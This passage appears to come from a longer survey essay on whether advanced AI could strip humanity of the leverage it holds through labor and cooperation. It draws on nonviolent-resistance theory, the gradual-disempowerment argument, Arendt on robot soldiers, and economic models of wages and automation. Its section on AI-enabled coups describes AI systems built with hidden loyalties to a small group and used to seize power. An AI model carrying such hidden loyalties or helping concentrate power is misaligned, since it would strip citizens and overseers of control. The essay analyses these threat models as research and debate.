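Writers on nonviolent resistance have also addressed this problem, with a more practical focus. Much of their field builds on the American political scientist Gene Sharp, who argued that a ruler personally has no more power than anyone else. In an excerpt published by the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict (2016), Sharp reasons that a ruler's power must therefore come from outside sources, such as money, skills, soldiers, police and people's belief in the ruler's right to rule. These sources depend closely on people's cooperation and obedience, so the ruler can no longer rule if enough people refuse to cooperate.

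Emerson gives an example of the same idea. A dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty would back the dean. But if the dean ordered the professor to polish the dean's car, the faculty would side with the professor.

Sharp's argument shows that a ruler needs some people's cooperation, but not that he needs the cooperation of the people who are resisting. The dean's power over one professor depends on the other professors, and a king's power over a province may depend on soldiers from other provinces. A group that contributes nothing to the ruler's power cannot weaken him by refusing to cooperate.

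In a 1989 book on Israel and the Palestinians, the Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung proposed a remedy he called the great chain of nonviolence. According to the guide to the literature at civilresistance.info, the idea addresses the social and psychological distance between oppressors and oppressed. An oppressor who sees the victims as barely human will not be moved by their suffering. The victims therefore have to reach people closer to the oppressor, who may reach others closer still, until someone the oppressor has to listen to takes up the cause.

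Ralph Summy, another peace researcher, restated the problem in terms of need in *Nonviolence and the case of the extremely ruthless opponent* (1994). He examined the common belief that nonviolence fails against rulers who are cruel enough, and asked whether critics were right to focus on ruthlessness. In the version in *Legacy and Future of Nonviolence* (2021), he argues that a ruler can be as ruthless toward people he needs nothing from as toward people he considers subhuman, and that most cases of brutality involve some of both. He suggests that resisters with little or no hold over their opponent look for a third party on whom the opponent does depend, and persuade or force that party to act for them.

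This correction is useful because distance and lack of need require different remedies. Resisters can sometimes reduce distance by making their suffering visible and themselves familiar, but doing so does not make a government need their labor.

One of Summy's examples is the American civil rights movement. He says Black Southerners had only a weak hold over the white authorities in the South, but their protests horrified many Northerners. White liberals and black voters in the North had influence over national leaders, who then pressured the South by passing legislation and enforcing Supreme Court decisions. Summy probably understates the direct hold that black Southerners had, since boycotts hurt the bus companies and shops in Southern cities that relied on their business. But the rest of his account is easy to recognize, and it resembles how the Pelican Bay hunger strikers gained their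 settlement through courts and lawyers.

His other main example is the Vietnam War. He argues that the United States needed nothing from the Vietnamese communists, but that its leaders needed voters, a functioning army and the loyalty of young middle-class Americans, and that opposition among these groups forced a withdrawal. This is weaker evidence for nonviolent chains, because the Vietnamese were also fighting a war. Many of the Americans who turned against it did so at least partly because it was killing American soldiers, which is an effect of the power to disrupt.

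A chain also depends on every link. In 1953, prisoners at Vorkuta, a Soviet labor camp in the far north, went on strike over their conditions and kept going after some of their leaders were shot or disappeared. They had some direct power, since the camp existed for their labor, but Summy thinks they lasted as long as they did partly because their Russian guards sympathized. The guards slipped them supplies and carried leaflets between the camps. The prisoners lost this help when the authorities replaced the guards with soldiers from the Asian republics who did not speak Russian. The strike eventually collapsed, though the prisoners won some of their demands when they went back to work.

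## The argument that AI ends the need for humanity as a whole

When the Soviet authorities replaced the sympathetic guards at Vorkuta, they had to send other soldiers, and the camp then depended on the new guards as it had on the old ones. Most replacement of workers has followed this pattern, even when machines replaced them, because people had to build and repair the machines. Some people lose counter-power and others gain it, so we can learn little from these cases about whether humanity as a whole could lose it.

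If counter-power depends on need, a group loses the leverage it had from withholding its labor when its superior finds a good enough substitute. Extending this to humanity as a whole also requires that AI and robots could replace every group at once, including the people who make and maintain the machines. No other group would then gain the leverage that the replaced workers, officials or soldiers had lost.

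AI that could do any job would not end the need for humanity as a whole until there were enough chips, power plants and robots to do all the jobs at once. A company can easily replace any one truck driver, but a strike by every driver in the country would still stop deliveries, because there are not enough spare drivers. People who acted together would likewise keep some leverage for a while after AI could replace any one of them. That period might be short for office work, since software is quick to copy, and longer for physical work.

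### The six claims

The fullest statement of the argument comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper that first appeared in January 2025 under the title *Gradual Disempowerment*. Its subject is a loss of human influence that happens step by step, as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture, without any sudden takeover. The argument has six claims, roughly as follows:

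1. People take part in large social systems, such as economies and governments. They influence these systems, which in turn shape everyone's future. At present the systems serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep the systems in line explicitly, through actions such as voting and buying, and implicitly, because the systems rely on human labor and thought.
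3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence will weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. The systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may be better than people at earning those rewards.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of human influence in one can make the losses in others worse.
6. If these losses go on together, humanity may end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable even to keep itself alive.

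The first claim resembles Giddens's account of structure, where people sustain an economy or a state by taking part in it, and it in turn sets the conditions they act under. "Fairly well" is a generous description of many past and present governments, but the argument depends only on the weaker premise that people would be worse off if these systems did not rely on them.

The third claim is close to Emerson's theory, applied to whole systems instead of pairs of people. The sixth claim is much stronger than the rest and needs its own support, since people could lose much of their influence without losing nearly all of it, or without losing it permanently.

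### Explicit and implicit influence

Suppose a government orders its tax office to seize the home of everyone behind on their taxes. Voters can punish the government at the next election, which would be explicit influence. But several thousand clerks also have to carry out the order. Some have relatives who owe money. Some grant extensions, lose files or tell the minister that the plan will not work. The policy ends up milder than the order, even if none of the clerks thinks of this as resistance.

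Implicit influence is therefore broader than the power to withhold. A strike is a deliberate refusal, but a clerk may soften an order just by using her own judgment. Giddens had in mind subordinates who know how to use their resources, and a clerk who doesn't notice her own effect hardly fits his description. Even so, her influence would end if the government replaced her with software that applied the order exactly. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that implicit influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

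Explicit influence also depends on implicit influence, which is probably the most important step in the argument. Most people can influence companies through what they buy only because they earn wages. Votes can remove a president only if officials count them honestly and soldiers refuse to help a president who ignores the result. If AI replaced people in paid work, including officials and soldiers, people would still have the right to buy and to vote, but their purchases and votes would have less influence.

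### How the losses would happen

According to the argument, people would lose influence over the economy as wages became a smaller share of production. Suppose an economy produces goods worth 100, and 60 of that goes to wages. Wage earners then decide, by what they buy, what most of the economy makes. Now suppose AI raises production to 500 while total wages fall to 25. Wage earners are poorer, and they direct only 5 percent of production. If wages had instead risen to 75, they would be richer than before but would still direct only 15 percent. A rising standard of living would therefore not refute the argument, because people can live better while losing influence.

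Competition is supposed to drive this change even where nobody wants it. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine 2025), a series of essays, describes how this might happen inside a large company. The company first stops hiring junior staff, because AI does their work more cheaply. As the systems improve, it lays off the remaining juniors, then the managers, and perhaps eventually the executives. A chief executive who likes the staff and keeps them on loses business to a rival who replaces staff with AI. Drago and Laine acknowledge that regulation, unions and inertia could slow this down.

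Drago and Laine reject the objection that companies need customers among people with money to spend. They reply that an economy can serve the goals of owners and governments, such as holding territory, settling Mars or making themselves secure. A mine can sell metal to a robot factory, which sells robots to a power company, which sells electricity to the mine. The café chain in the nearby town would close, but the landlord and the power company might do very well.

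The state relies on people for taxes, administration and force. A government that taxes wages has a reason to want its citizens educated, healthy and employed. Drago and Laine report that in 2022 corporate taxes made up only 11.5 percent of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If AI companies came to provide most of the revenue, a finance minister would have more reason to attend to those companies and less to attend to schools. The essays compare such a government to one funded by oil, and evidence can test that comparison. Officials and soldiers matter for a different reason than taxpayers do, because they can refuse to carry out policies.

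Kulveit and colleagues include culture because people's beliefs and loyalties affect whether they act together. Until now, people have written and passed on songs, sermons and newspapers themselves, so ideas that did their believers great harm tended to have fewer people left to spread them. AI can produce and spread such material with much less human involvement, and the material that spreads best may be whatever holds attention or suits whoever pays for it. They add that governments could use AI to influence what people think and do, which would make it harder to organize against them.

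Something similar could happen between one person and one chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI, connects this individual scale to the larger one by considering teams of people and AI whose joint work reflects human values less well than people's own work would. If those teams still outcompete people working alone, more and more important work will depart from what people value, even though every team includes a person. Keeping a human "in the loop" therefore does not guarantee much implicit influence, because a person who approves whatever the software proposes contributes little judgment.

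The losses would also remove people's defenses against further losses. People who lost their jobs might vote to tax AI companies and share out the money. But by then the government might depend on those companies for revenue and fear falling behind countries that taxed them less. People could organize to press the government harder, but the news, entertainment and private advice they relied on would come largely from AI.

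It could also work the other way, at least early on. A government that still answers to its voters can protect jobs and restrict what companies do with AI, and people with jobs have the money and leverage to keep it accountable. The fifth claim implies that gains and losses will tend to spread. Whether the losses outpace the gains depends on how quickly companies and governments stop needing people, compared with how quickly people respond.

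### When nobody else needs them either

People have rarely had to rely on one superior's need for them, because an employee whom one company doesn't need can look for another that does. For example, a weaver might earn 60 a day at a mill and be able to earn 50 at the docks. If the mill buys machines and dismisses her, she loses 10 a day. If the docks and every other employer have machines too, the same dismissal costs her all 60.

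The option to leave also helps people who never use it. Drago and Laine give the example of technology companies, which gave their programmers free meals and laundry mainly because a dissatisfied programmer could join a competitor or start one. If no competitor wanted programmers, a company could take away the perks and then cut pay.

Starting a business would also become harder. Investors have had to back unusual people, who are difficult to find and often unwilling to take orders. Drago and Laine suggest that an investor might instead fund hundreds of companies run entirely by AI. Emigrating would become harder too, because countries admit foreign workers largely for their economic contribution. A ruler who no longer needed his subjects might be glad to see them leave, but they would have trouble finding a country that would admit them.

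General substitution would also weaken the great chain of nonviolence, in which people who have no hold over their opponent appeal to someone who does. Black Southerners could use this method because national leaders needed Northern votes. If the leaders at the far end of the chain no longer depended on anyone, it would not matter how many sympathetic people the resisters reached. People also could not form a coalition with their replacements unless somebody had built AI systems able and willing to take their side.

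These exits need not all close at once, since countries and industries adopt technology at different speeds. A person needs only one good alternative, but many openings would have to remain for most people to have one. If only one employer in ten still wanted people, applicants from the other nine would compete for those jobs and push down pay. The argument therefore requires AI to replace human labor across most of the economy and in most of the places where people could go, but not everywhere.

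### Soldiers who cannot refuse

People worried about machines replacing soldiers before they worried about machines replacing office workers. In *On Violence*, the political philosopher Hannah Arendt (1969) defined power much more narrowly than Giddens did, as a group's ability to act together, which lasts only as long as the group holds together. She argued that violence relies on implements, such as guns, and that no government can survive on violence alone. Even a ruler who governed by torture needed secret police and informers. Slaveholders, whose slaves outnumbered them, depended on the organized support of other slaveholders.

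Arendt used this to explain why revolutions happen. Governments have always had far better weapons than rebels with bottles and homemade firebombs, so improvements in weapons made little difference. Rebels have won when the army stopped obeying. In the Hungarian revolution of 1956, weapons changed hands within hours in some places. During the 1968 student protests in France, President de Gaulle went to see his generals in Germany and, by Arendt's account, had to make concessions to get their support.

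She allowed one exception, robot soldiers, which "would eliminate the human factor completely" and might let one man destroy whomever he pleased by pushing a button. She mentioned this only in passing. *Reflections on Violence* (Arendt, 1969), the essay on which the book was based, had repeated a forecast that robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years", which was wrong by decades at least. But her reasoning does not depend on the date. *Artificial Intelligence and Total Domination* (Berkowitz, 2022) applies her remark to AI, which it describes as helping authoritarian regimes that rely on violence because they lack support.

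Arendt's exception applies to the power to disrupt as well as the power to withhold. When crowds have prevailed against armies, it has usually been because some soldiers refused to shoot or their officers feared they would refuse. Crowds have seldom beaten a determined army in a fight. They could not win through such refusals against machines that always obeyed. People could still sabotage what they could reach or try to hack the machines, but they could not shame or persuade them.

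A ruler with such an army would still have no power in Arendt's sense, because she thought violence could destroy power but never create it. He could drive people off their land but not make them cooperate. That would be a serious weakness if he needed farmers and clerks. If machines did that work too, it would matter mainly when he wanted people's company or approval.

The push-button ruler would also need the army to obey him in particular. As long as people write the software, guard the factories or make the repairs, they can refuse, and their counter-power might be very large because there would be so few of them. He is a realistic danger only if AI has replaced these people too, or if he can watch them closely enough to prevent them from refusing.

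### Who would gain the lost power

Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, expects the benefits to go to elites. He notes that dictatorship was the normal form of government for most of the five thousand years that states have existed, while democracy has been common for only about two hundred. He explains the change using a theory from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, which holds that elites accept democracy when they have little to lose from it or when refusing it would be dangerous. Garfinkel argues that industrialization changed both conditions and that full automation could reverse the change.

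| | Farming economy | Industrial economy | Fully automated economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What elites lose by accepting democracy | Often their land, which is easy to divide | Less, since factories are hard to divide and educated workers raise profits | Possibly a great deal, since many people live on welfare and elites gain nothing from educating them |
| What elites risk by refusing it | Less, with a scattered rural population | More, with crowded cities, mass armies and supply chains that unrest can stop | Little, if machines do the work, fight the wars and suppress the protests |

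Garfinkel admits that theories of democratization are hard to confirm and that the one he borrows leaves out culture. He still sees about a four in five chance that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, a substantially smaller share of people will live in proper democracies. One reader objected that he had not counted how often trends of this length reverse, and that odds closer to even might be wiser until someone does. The objection seems right about the number, but it does not affect the argument in the table. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) takes up the same question and also treats modern democracy as the product of unusual conditions that may not last.

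Drago and Laine expect the power to go to states, AI companies and owners of capital. They give two reasons why the powerful look after ordinary people: people bring in money, and they can help the powerful keep power or take it from them. AI that did all the work would remove the first reason. It would weaken the second if it also helped governments spot opposition early and put it down.

Drago and Laine's essays describe a best case that resembles a richer and more unequal Norway, where everybody lives well but hardly anyone can rise. In the worst case, humanity dies out. According to a note added to *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier version of one chapter, the main worry is humanity's collective position, and inequality between people comes second. Drago and Laine say that people will probably control the powerful organizations only "for a while". So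 they predict that a few people will gain at first, but leave open whether those people will keep their gains.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a much quicker route. People who plan a coup have always needed help from some soldiers and officials and the acquiescence of many more. The paper identifies three ways AI could make up for a lack of helpers. Heads of government or of companies could replace staff with AI that is loyal to them personally. Somebody could build hidden loyalties into systems that other people then install. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it for planning, hacking or developing weapons.

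For a coup of this kind, AI would have to replace only the people whose refusal could stop it, who might number in the thousands, rather than most workers. Citizens could lose their power over the government while the economy still needed nearly all of them. They could then strike, as people have against earlier coups, but the new rulers would have more ways to break the strike.

Drago and Laine are less sure that AI makes coups easier. A coup would need fewer people to cooperate, as Davidson and his co-authors say. But designers could program an army's software to restrict who may give which orders, and this might constrain a general more than custom and law do now. The effect would depend largely on who wrote the rules and who could change them.

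Unlike these writers, Kulveit and colleagues argue that the lost power need not go to anyone. Owners and ministers would face the same competition as everybody else, and might have to follow their AI systems' advice or fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that making each system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

This disagreement affects what people should do. If the danger is that a few people seize control, spreading access to powerful AI and building systems that refuse to assist in a coup would help. Neither measure would do much about competition that pushes every company and government to replace people. An authority strong enough to stop that competition would be an attractive target for anyone planning a coup. Drago and Laine reject a single dominant power for a similar reason, since nobody could correct it if it became corrupt.

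### Criticism of the argument

The argument has to explain how people could lose control of machines that obey them. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a sympathetic review, calls this the "Phase 2" problem, the one that remains after people have made AI safe and obedient. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more skeptical. It estimates that this kind of disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that does not share human aims.

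The skeptical case is strongest for owners. A shareholder with a faithful and very capable AI adviser could ask it whether she was losing control of her company and what to do about it, so she would be better informed than any shareholder today. The case is less reassuring for everyone else, because someone who owns nothing the economy needs may have excellent advice but no means of acting on it. If the skeptics are right that owners will keep control, that undermines the prediction that nobody gains, but not Garfinkel's prediction.

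*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and AI that shared their aims could decide better and perhaps give them more effective control of their situation. This is a fair objection to treating every loss of influence as a disaster, but it doesn't answer the claim about counter-power, because even a child with excellent guardians cannot dismiss them. How much the loss matters depends partly on whether people could take back the decisions if the AI, or those who ran it, began to treat them badly.

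Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) focus on that condition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They argue that delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing a system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss has to explain how each of these would fail, and evidence for one failure is not evidence for the others. This is a good criticism of the sixth claim, because Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect human influence to weaken but do not show that it would fall below the level people need to regain what they had lost.

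*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects more broadly that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe AI taking over decisions while nobody challenges it. People do challenge new technologies, through unions, courts, elections and refusal to use them, and an account that leaves this out is too simple. The objection is partly fair, but Kulveit and colleagues discuss ways to slow or prevent the process, though they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. They also explain why challenges might become less effective. A union, for example, has less power over a company with no employees.

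*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that people could deal with the problems as they emerge. But voters and workers would be in the best position to act while companies and governments still needed them, when the problems would be mildest and easiest to put off. Drago and Laine make a similar reply to people who hope AI will provide better tools for cooperating. They think such tools may come, but expect AI to replace workers first.

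## The view that human work will stay necessary

The prediction that AI will end the need for humanity assumes that AI can take over nearly everything people do. If some essential work always stayed with people, companies and governments would still have to bargain with the people who did it. Some defenders of the view that human work will stay necessary accept that machines may become better than people at every task.

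### Comparative advantage

The oldest defense of this view is comparative advantage, an idea from the theory of international trade. A country gains by specializing in what it does best relative to the other things it could do, even if another country does all of them better. The economist Daniel Susskind, in *What Will Remain for People to Do*, imagines that the footballer Lionel Messi is secretly also the world's fastest knitter. Messi should still leave the knitting to others, because each hour of knitting would cost him an hour's income from football.

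The economics blogger Noah Smith applies the idea to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, first published in 2024 and reposted in 2026. Suppose a certain amount of computing can produce $1,000 of value by acting as a doctor for an hour, while a human doctor produces $200. If the same computing could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer, using it as a doctor would waste $1,000. It is better to have AI do the engineering and let the human see the patients, even though she produces a fifth as much value as AI would in that job.

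The argument depends on a limit that applies to AI and not to people. Smith thinks computing power is such a limit, because it will always be limited and its best uses will become more valuable as the world gets richer. He does not think this guarantees anyone a job. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after cars arrived, but their owners had better uses for the land and effort that horses took up. People and AI both need energy and land, and the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford food. Smith therefore favors some legal limit on the resources that data centers use.

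Comparative advantage also doesn't determine how much people are paid. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss* notes that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few tasks and still earn a fraction of their present pay. Susskind agrees, and in some of his models wages fall to zero as people crowd into a shrinking set of tasks. The principle may not even predict which tasks people will do. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) show in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that it can fail when AI does several steps in a row, presumably because handing a middle step back to a person can lose more than it gains.

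### Tasks that hold up all the others

People would be in a much stronger position if the rest of the economy could not run without their work. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model production as a set of essential tasks, which they call weak links. In a simple case with two tasks, machines do an amount *a* of one and people do an amount *b* of the other. With one plausible setting of their formula, output is 1 ÷ (1/*a* + 1/*b*).

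| Machines' task | People's task | Output | People's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 100 | 10 | 9.1 | 91% |
| Nearly unlimited | 10 | Nearly 10 | Nearly 100% |

Better machines raise output only until the human task limits it, and most of the gain goes to the people who do that task. If they all stopped, output would fall to zero in every row. So progress in AI could increase the power people have from withholding their labor, as long as AI could not do their remaining tasks.

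Jones and Tonetti use American data to estimate how quickly machines might take over the weak links. If AI continues the broad pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as the computer industry did, growth explodes around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links. The figures are preliminary, and the list of tasks that industries had automated came from ChatGPT. Both scenarios assume past rates of automation, so they are a poor guide if AI automates tasks faster than the computer industry did.

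Something similar can happen within a single job. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, argue that a worker who hands some tasks to a machine has more time for the rest, and that pay can rise because those remaining tasks become more valuable. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews documents and can think harder about strategy. But Gans adds that once full automation becomes credible, the firm has a better alternative to the worker, and the effect on pay is harder to predict.

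### Deciding, checking and taking responsibility

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make probably the best-known recent case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They accept that AI may keep improving indefinitely, but expect it to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. Meanwhile, people would move to tasks not yet automated. More and more jobs would consist of telling AI what to do, monitoring it and stepping in when it goes wrong, much as factory workers now watch over assembly lines. Companies would be tempted to let AI do larger jobs from end to end, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect the resulting errors to deter them.

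Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, apply this to programming. Engineers decide what to build, write the code, check it, and answer for it. AI now does much of the writing, but in a study they cite of 100,000 developers, an eightfold increase in lines of code led to only 30 percent more releases. They think people will keep deciding and checking even if AI becomes reliable, because societies can choose to hold people accountable through liability law and industry-specific rules.

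*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a growth model. If companies use far more AI than people can check, the economy fills up with work that looks useful but isn't. On this account, people are still needed to set the direction, verify the results and accept liability for them.

This is perhaps the most realistic version of the view, since courts, licenses and professional standards already exist. But if companies need people because AI makes mistakes, those people will lose leverage as it makes fewer. If companies need them because a law requires a human signature, their leverage depends on whoever can change the law. Such a law gives doctors some power over a hospital but much less over a government that could repeal it. In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that when a person must approve every decision, usually either the person approves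 without checking or the system loses out to a less safe competitor.

### Work that people want a person to do

Computers have been able to beat the world chess champion since 1997, yet chess is more popular than ever. Susskind explains that people care about how someone does something as well as the result. They admire human achievement, and someone who is dying may want the company of a person who can feel what they are going through. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, make the same point about athletes, whose struggle is a large part of what fans pay to see.

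Susskind doubts that all these preferences would survive. Few patients would insist on a human doctor no matter how much better the machine became, and audiences might come to prefer music by AI. Some demand for human company and performance would probably last, but it would be a more reliable source of income than of power. Organizers can replace a tennis player who refuses to play. If every player refused, fans would lose something they love, but the power stations and the army would run as before. A strike by nurses would do much more harm, but mostly to patients and little to a ruler with a private nurse.

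### The people who keep AI running

AI still needs a lot of human work. People build the chip factories, run the power plants, lay the cables and label the data. Jacobin's *The Sorcerer’s Apprentice Problem in the Age of AI* calls AI "wholly dependent on human labor" and criticizes accounts of technological revolutions for leaving out the workers who train it. Its example is Neo, a household robot that can act on its own but that a person can also control remotely.

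These workers have leverage for now, especially where few others could do their jobs. But if robots could do every job, they could also make chips and run power plants. So although people are necessary today, the present dependence on them doesn't show that they always will be.

### Being employed and being needed

Most of these arguments are about whether people will have jobs. But a person can have a job and still be unable to hurt the employer by refusing to do it.

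Suppose an hour of bookkeeping is worth $40 to a company, which pays its bookkeeper $25. Then AI becomes able to do an hour of her work with 50 cents of computing, and the company can buy as much computing as it likes. It will no longer pay her more than about 50 cents an hour. If she accepts that wage, she keeps her job, but if she then refuses to work, the company can run the AI for the same price and lose nothing. If she had settled for 45 cents, her refusal would cost the company 5 cents an hour. A strike by all the bookkeepers in the country would not help, because companies could buy enough computing to replace them all at once.

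This could happen even if AI were not free. AI would only have to be plentiful and cheaper than keeping a person alive, as a reply to Tabarrok's case for labor in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* observes. Barnett (2025) takes that possibility seriously in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*.

Suppose computing is scarce, and its other uses are so valuable that renting enough for an hour of bookkeeping costs $30. The company would now pay the bookkeeper up to $30, more than she earned before AI. If she is paid $30 and refuses alone, the company rents the computing and again loses nothing, so even a high wage does not show that she has any leverage. But if millions of people refuse together, companies have to bid against each other for a limited supply of computing. If the price rises to $38, the company's gain from each hour of bookkeeping falls from $10 to $2. The workers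 have leverage only as a group, like truck drivers in a national strike.

### Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what happens when computing does not stay scarce. People or computers can do each kind of work in his model, and the amount done is

human labor + computing ÷ α,

where α is the computing it takes to replicate one unit of human work. He assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, which is his definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that the total amount of computing grows without limit. Computers control machines to do physical work. A therapist's human touch makes α larger, he suggests, but enough computing could make up for its absence.

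He then divides work into two kinds:

- **Bottleneck work** is essential to growth. Output cannot keep growing unless this work grows too or becomes infinitely valuable. His possible examples include producing food and energy, logistics, science and national security.
- **Supplementary work** is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. He suggests hospitality, crafts, customer support, judging court cases and perhaps academic economics.

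In the long run, computers take on all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. Comparative advantage does not prevent this. In Smith's example, if AI did only engineering and people did only medicine, the economy would get ever more engineering while the number of doctors stayed the same. An additional doctor would eventually be worth far more than an additional engineer, so AI would start seeing patients as well. Restrepo notes that trade theory never required both sides to specialize, since a country much larger than its trading partner makes both goods.

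If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is *A* × (*Q* + *H*). Here *Q* is the amount of computing, *H* is the computing needed to replicate everyone's work, and *A* is the output from one unit of computing. A worker earns the value of the computing their work saves, like the bookkeeper who earns 50 cents. People who do supplementary work that has not been automated earn less than the cost of replicating them, since otherwise automating their work would be profitable. Labor's share of income is at most *H* ÷ (*Q* + *H*), which approaches zero as computing grows.

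In this model, workers lose leverage as *Q* grows. If *A* is 1 and *H* is 100, wages make up half of all income when *Q* is also 100. When *Q* reaches 9,900, people still earn 100 in total, but that is 1 percent of income. If everyone then stopped working, output would fall by 1 percent, but the owners of the computing would lose nothing, because they would save the same amount in wages. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that in the AGI world "we would not be missed".

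His forecast for living standards is fairly optimistic. Total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because a group of workers could always produce things the old way on their own. Under his equations, wages could even keep rising if AI also improved technology, though labor's share would still shrink toward zero. He admits that the argument for higher wages fails if the workers need land or energy that the AI economy also uses. Thompson and colleagues also worry about politics, because the owners of AI might become so powerful that they no longer had to pay workers what their work was worth.

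### The assumptions that decide the matter

In Restrepo's model, people would keep their leverage if computing stopped growing or if AI could not do some bottleneck task at any price. Thompson and colleagues give reasons to doubt that computing will grow endlessly. The yearly improvement in ordinary microprocessors fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018, though the chips used for AI kept improving for longer. They also criticize Restrepo for assuming that computing grows without modeling how it is produced. The omission matters because if making chips always required people, computing could not grow without limit unless those people cooperated.

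*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) splits production into cognitive work, which computers take over, and physical work, which includes at least one essential task that only people can do. In its main version, labor's share of income settles at the weight of physical work in production. If that weight is 0.3, people keep 30 percent of income however much computing there is, and output stops if they all stop working. But the result requires that no amount of computing could ever do the task. If AI could do it with an enormous amount of computing, growth in computing would eventually make it worth automating.

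The task must also be essential to the economy. Thompson and colleagues show that growth could continue if AI did only enough of the work to sustain it, even if people always did some other things, such as sport. A single job that the economy could not run without would therefore protect human leverage more than a long list of inessential jobs that only people can do.

It would be unwise to rely on there always being an essential job that only people can do. Robots would have to improve to take over all essential work, but no known principle reserves any of it for people. During the transition, though, tasks that still need people could remain bottlenecks for years and matter a great deal.

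### How few people would be enough

If the whole economy depended on one human task, the small number of people who did it could bring the economy to a stop. Suppose 10,000 engineers were the only people who could keep the power grid running. They could refuse to work until the government restored everybody else's pensions. People whose labor nobody needed would then have some power through the engineers.

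The engineers might not use their power to help everyone else. If the owners of the economy earned $10 trillion a year, they could buy off 10,000 engineers with $10 million each for 1 percent of that income. A group that small would also be easy to watch. Engineers would be more likely to refuse a deal that left others out if they had unemployed friends and relatives, or belonged to a strong union that included other people.

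The engineers also have to be hard to replace with other people. If any of a hundred million unemployed adults could learn the job in a month, the engineers could be replaced even though the task still required a human. A strike would work only if nearly everyone who could learn the job refused to take it. Skills that take ten years to learn would give more secure leverage, but to fewer people.

Weak links also help people who want to disrupt the economy. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that damage to one link can be very costly, as when someone uses AI to attack the financial system. The same weakness would make a few cables or substations valuable targets for people who had no work to withhold.

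Employers would have a strong reason to automate the engineers' job first, since it would be the most expensive and dangerous one to leave to humans. In Restrepo's account of a transition limited by what AI can do, workers whose tasks AI cannot yet perform earn large premiums, which disappear when AI takes over the last of those tasks. The engineers' leverage might therefore be greatest shortly before it ended. To help everyone else after that, they would have to use their leverage to win something that did not depend on their work, such as legal rights or part ownership of the machines.

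## The view that rights and property can replace the power of labor

On the fourth of the five views, doing needed work is only one source of power, and people could keep some power over governments and companies after AI took over the work if they had secure rights and owned a share of the machines. Hundreds of millions of people already live without doing work that an employer or a government needs. A retired teacher, for example, still receives her pension every month, and her vote counts as much as an engineer's.

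### Power without work

Pensioners, children and many disabled people receive large transfers from the rest of society. In the United States, Social Security pays about 70 million people, most of them retired, and takes up about a fifth of federal spending. Politicians of both parties are afraid to cut it.

Shareholders have more direct power. Someone who inherits most of a mining company can replace its board, and through the board its chief executive, without ever having worked there. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, put capital's share of output at about a third, so a good deal of income already goes to people for what they own.

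Children are the weakest of these examples because they have protection without much counter-power. They get schooling and medical care, but they can't vote and seldom control property. If people in an AI economy were like children, their welfare would depend on how those in charge felt about them. The fourth view holds only if they are more like pensioners, who can vote against a government, or shareholders, who can give orders.

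In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 blog post, the economist Robin Hanson argued that people living among far more capable robots should care more about whether the robots obey the law and respect property than about whether they share human values. If the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected people, people could live comfortably on their investments, as retirees do.

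Hanson's argument does not require people to own a large share of the economy. If the economy grew a thousandfold and people's share of it fell to 1 percent, they would still have ten times today's total income, and they might be content with that if the law reliably protected it.

But most people own little, so other defenders want to spread ownership first. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* argues that as labor loses value, wealth will mostly go to those who "own the robots," so more people should own them. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) adds that public stakes in large companies bring civic benefits that critics of such deals overlook.

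### The votes on data centers

On November 3, 2026, American voters decided 41 local measures on data centers, which house the computers that run AI, and went against the AI industry in 40 of them, as Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. The measures were spread over ten states. Ohio had 21 and Illinois had seven, according to Trapnell (2026) in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*.

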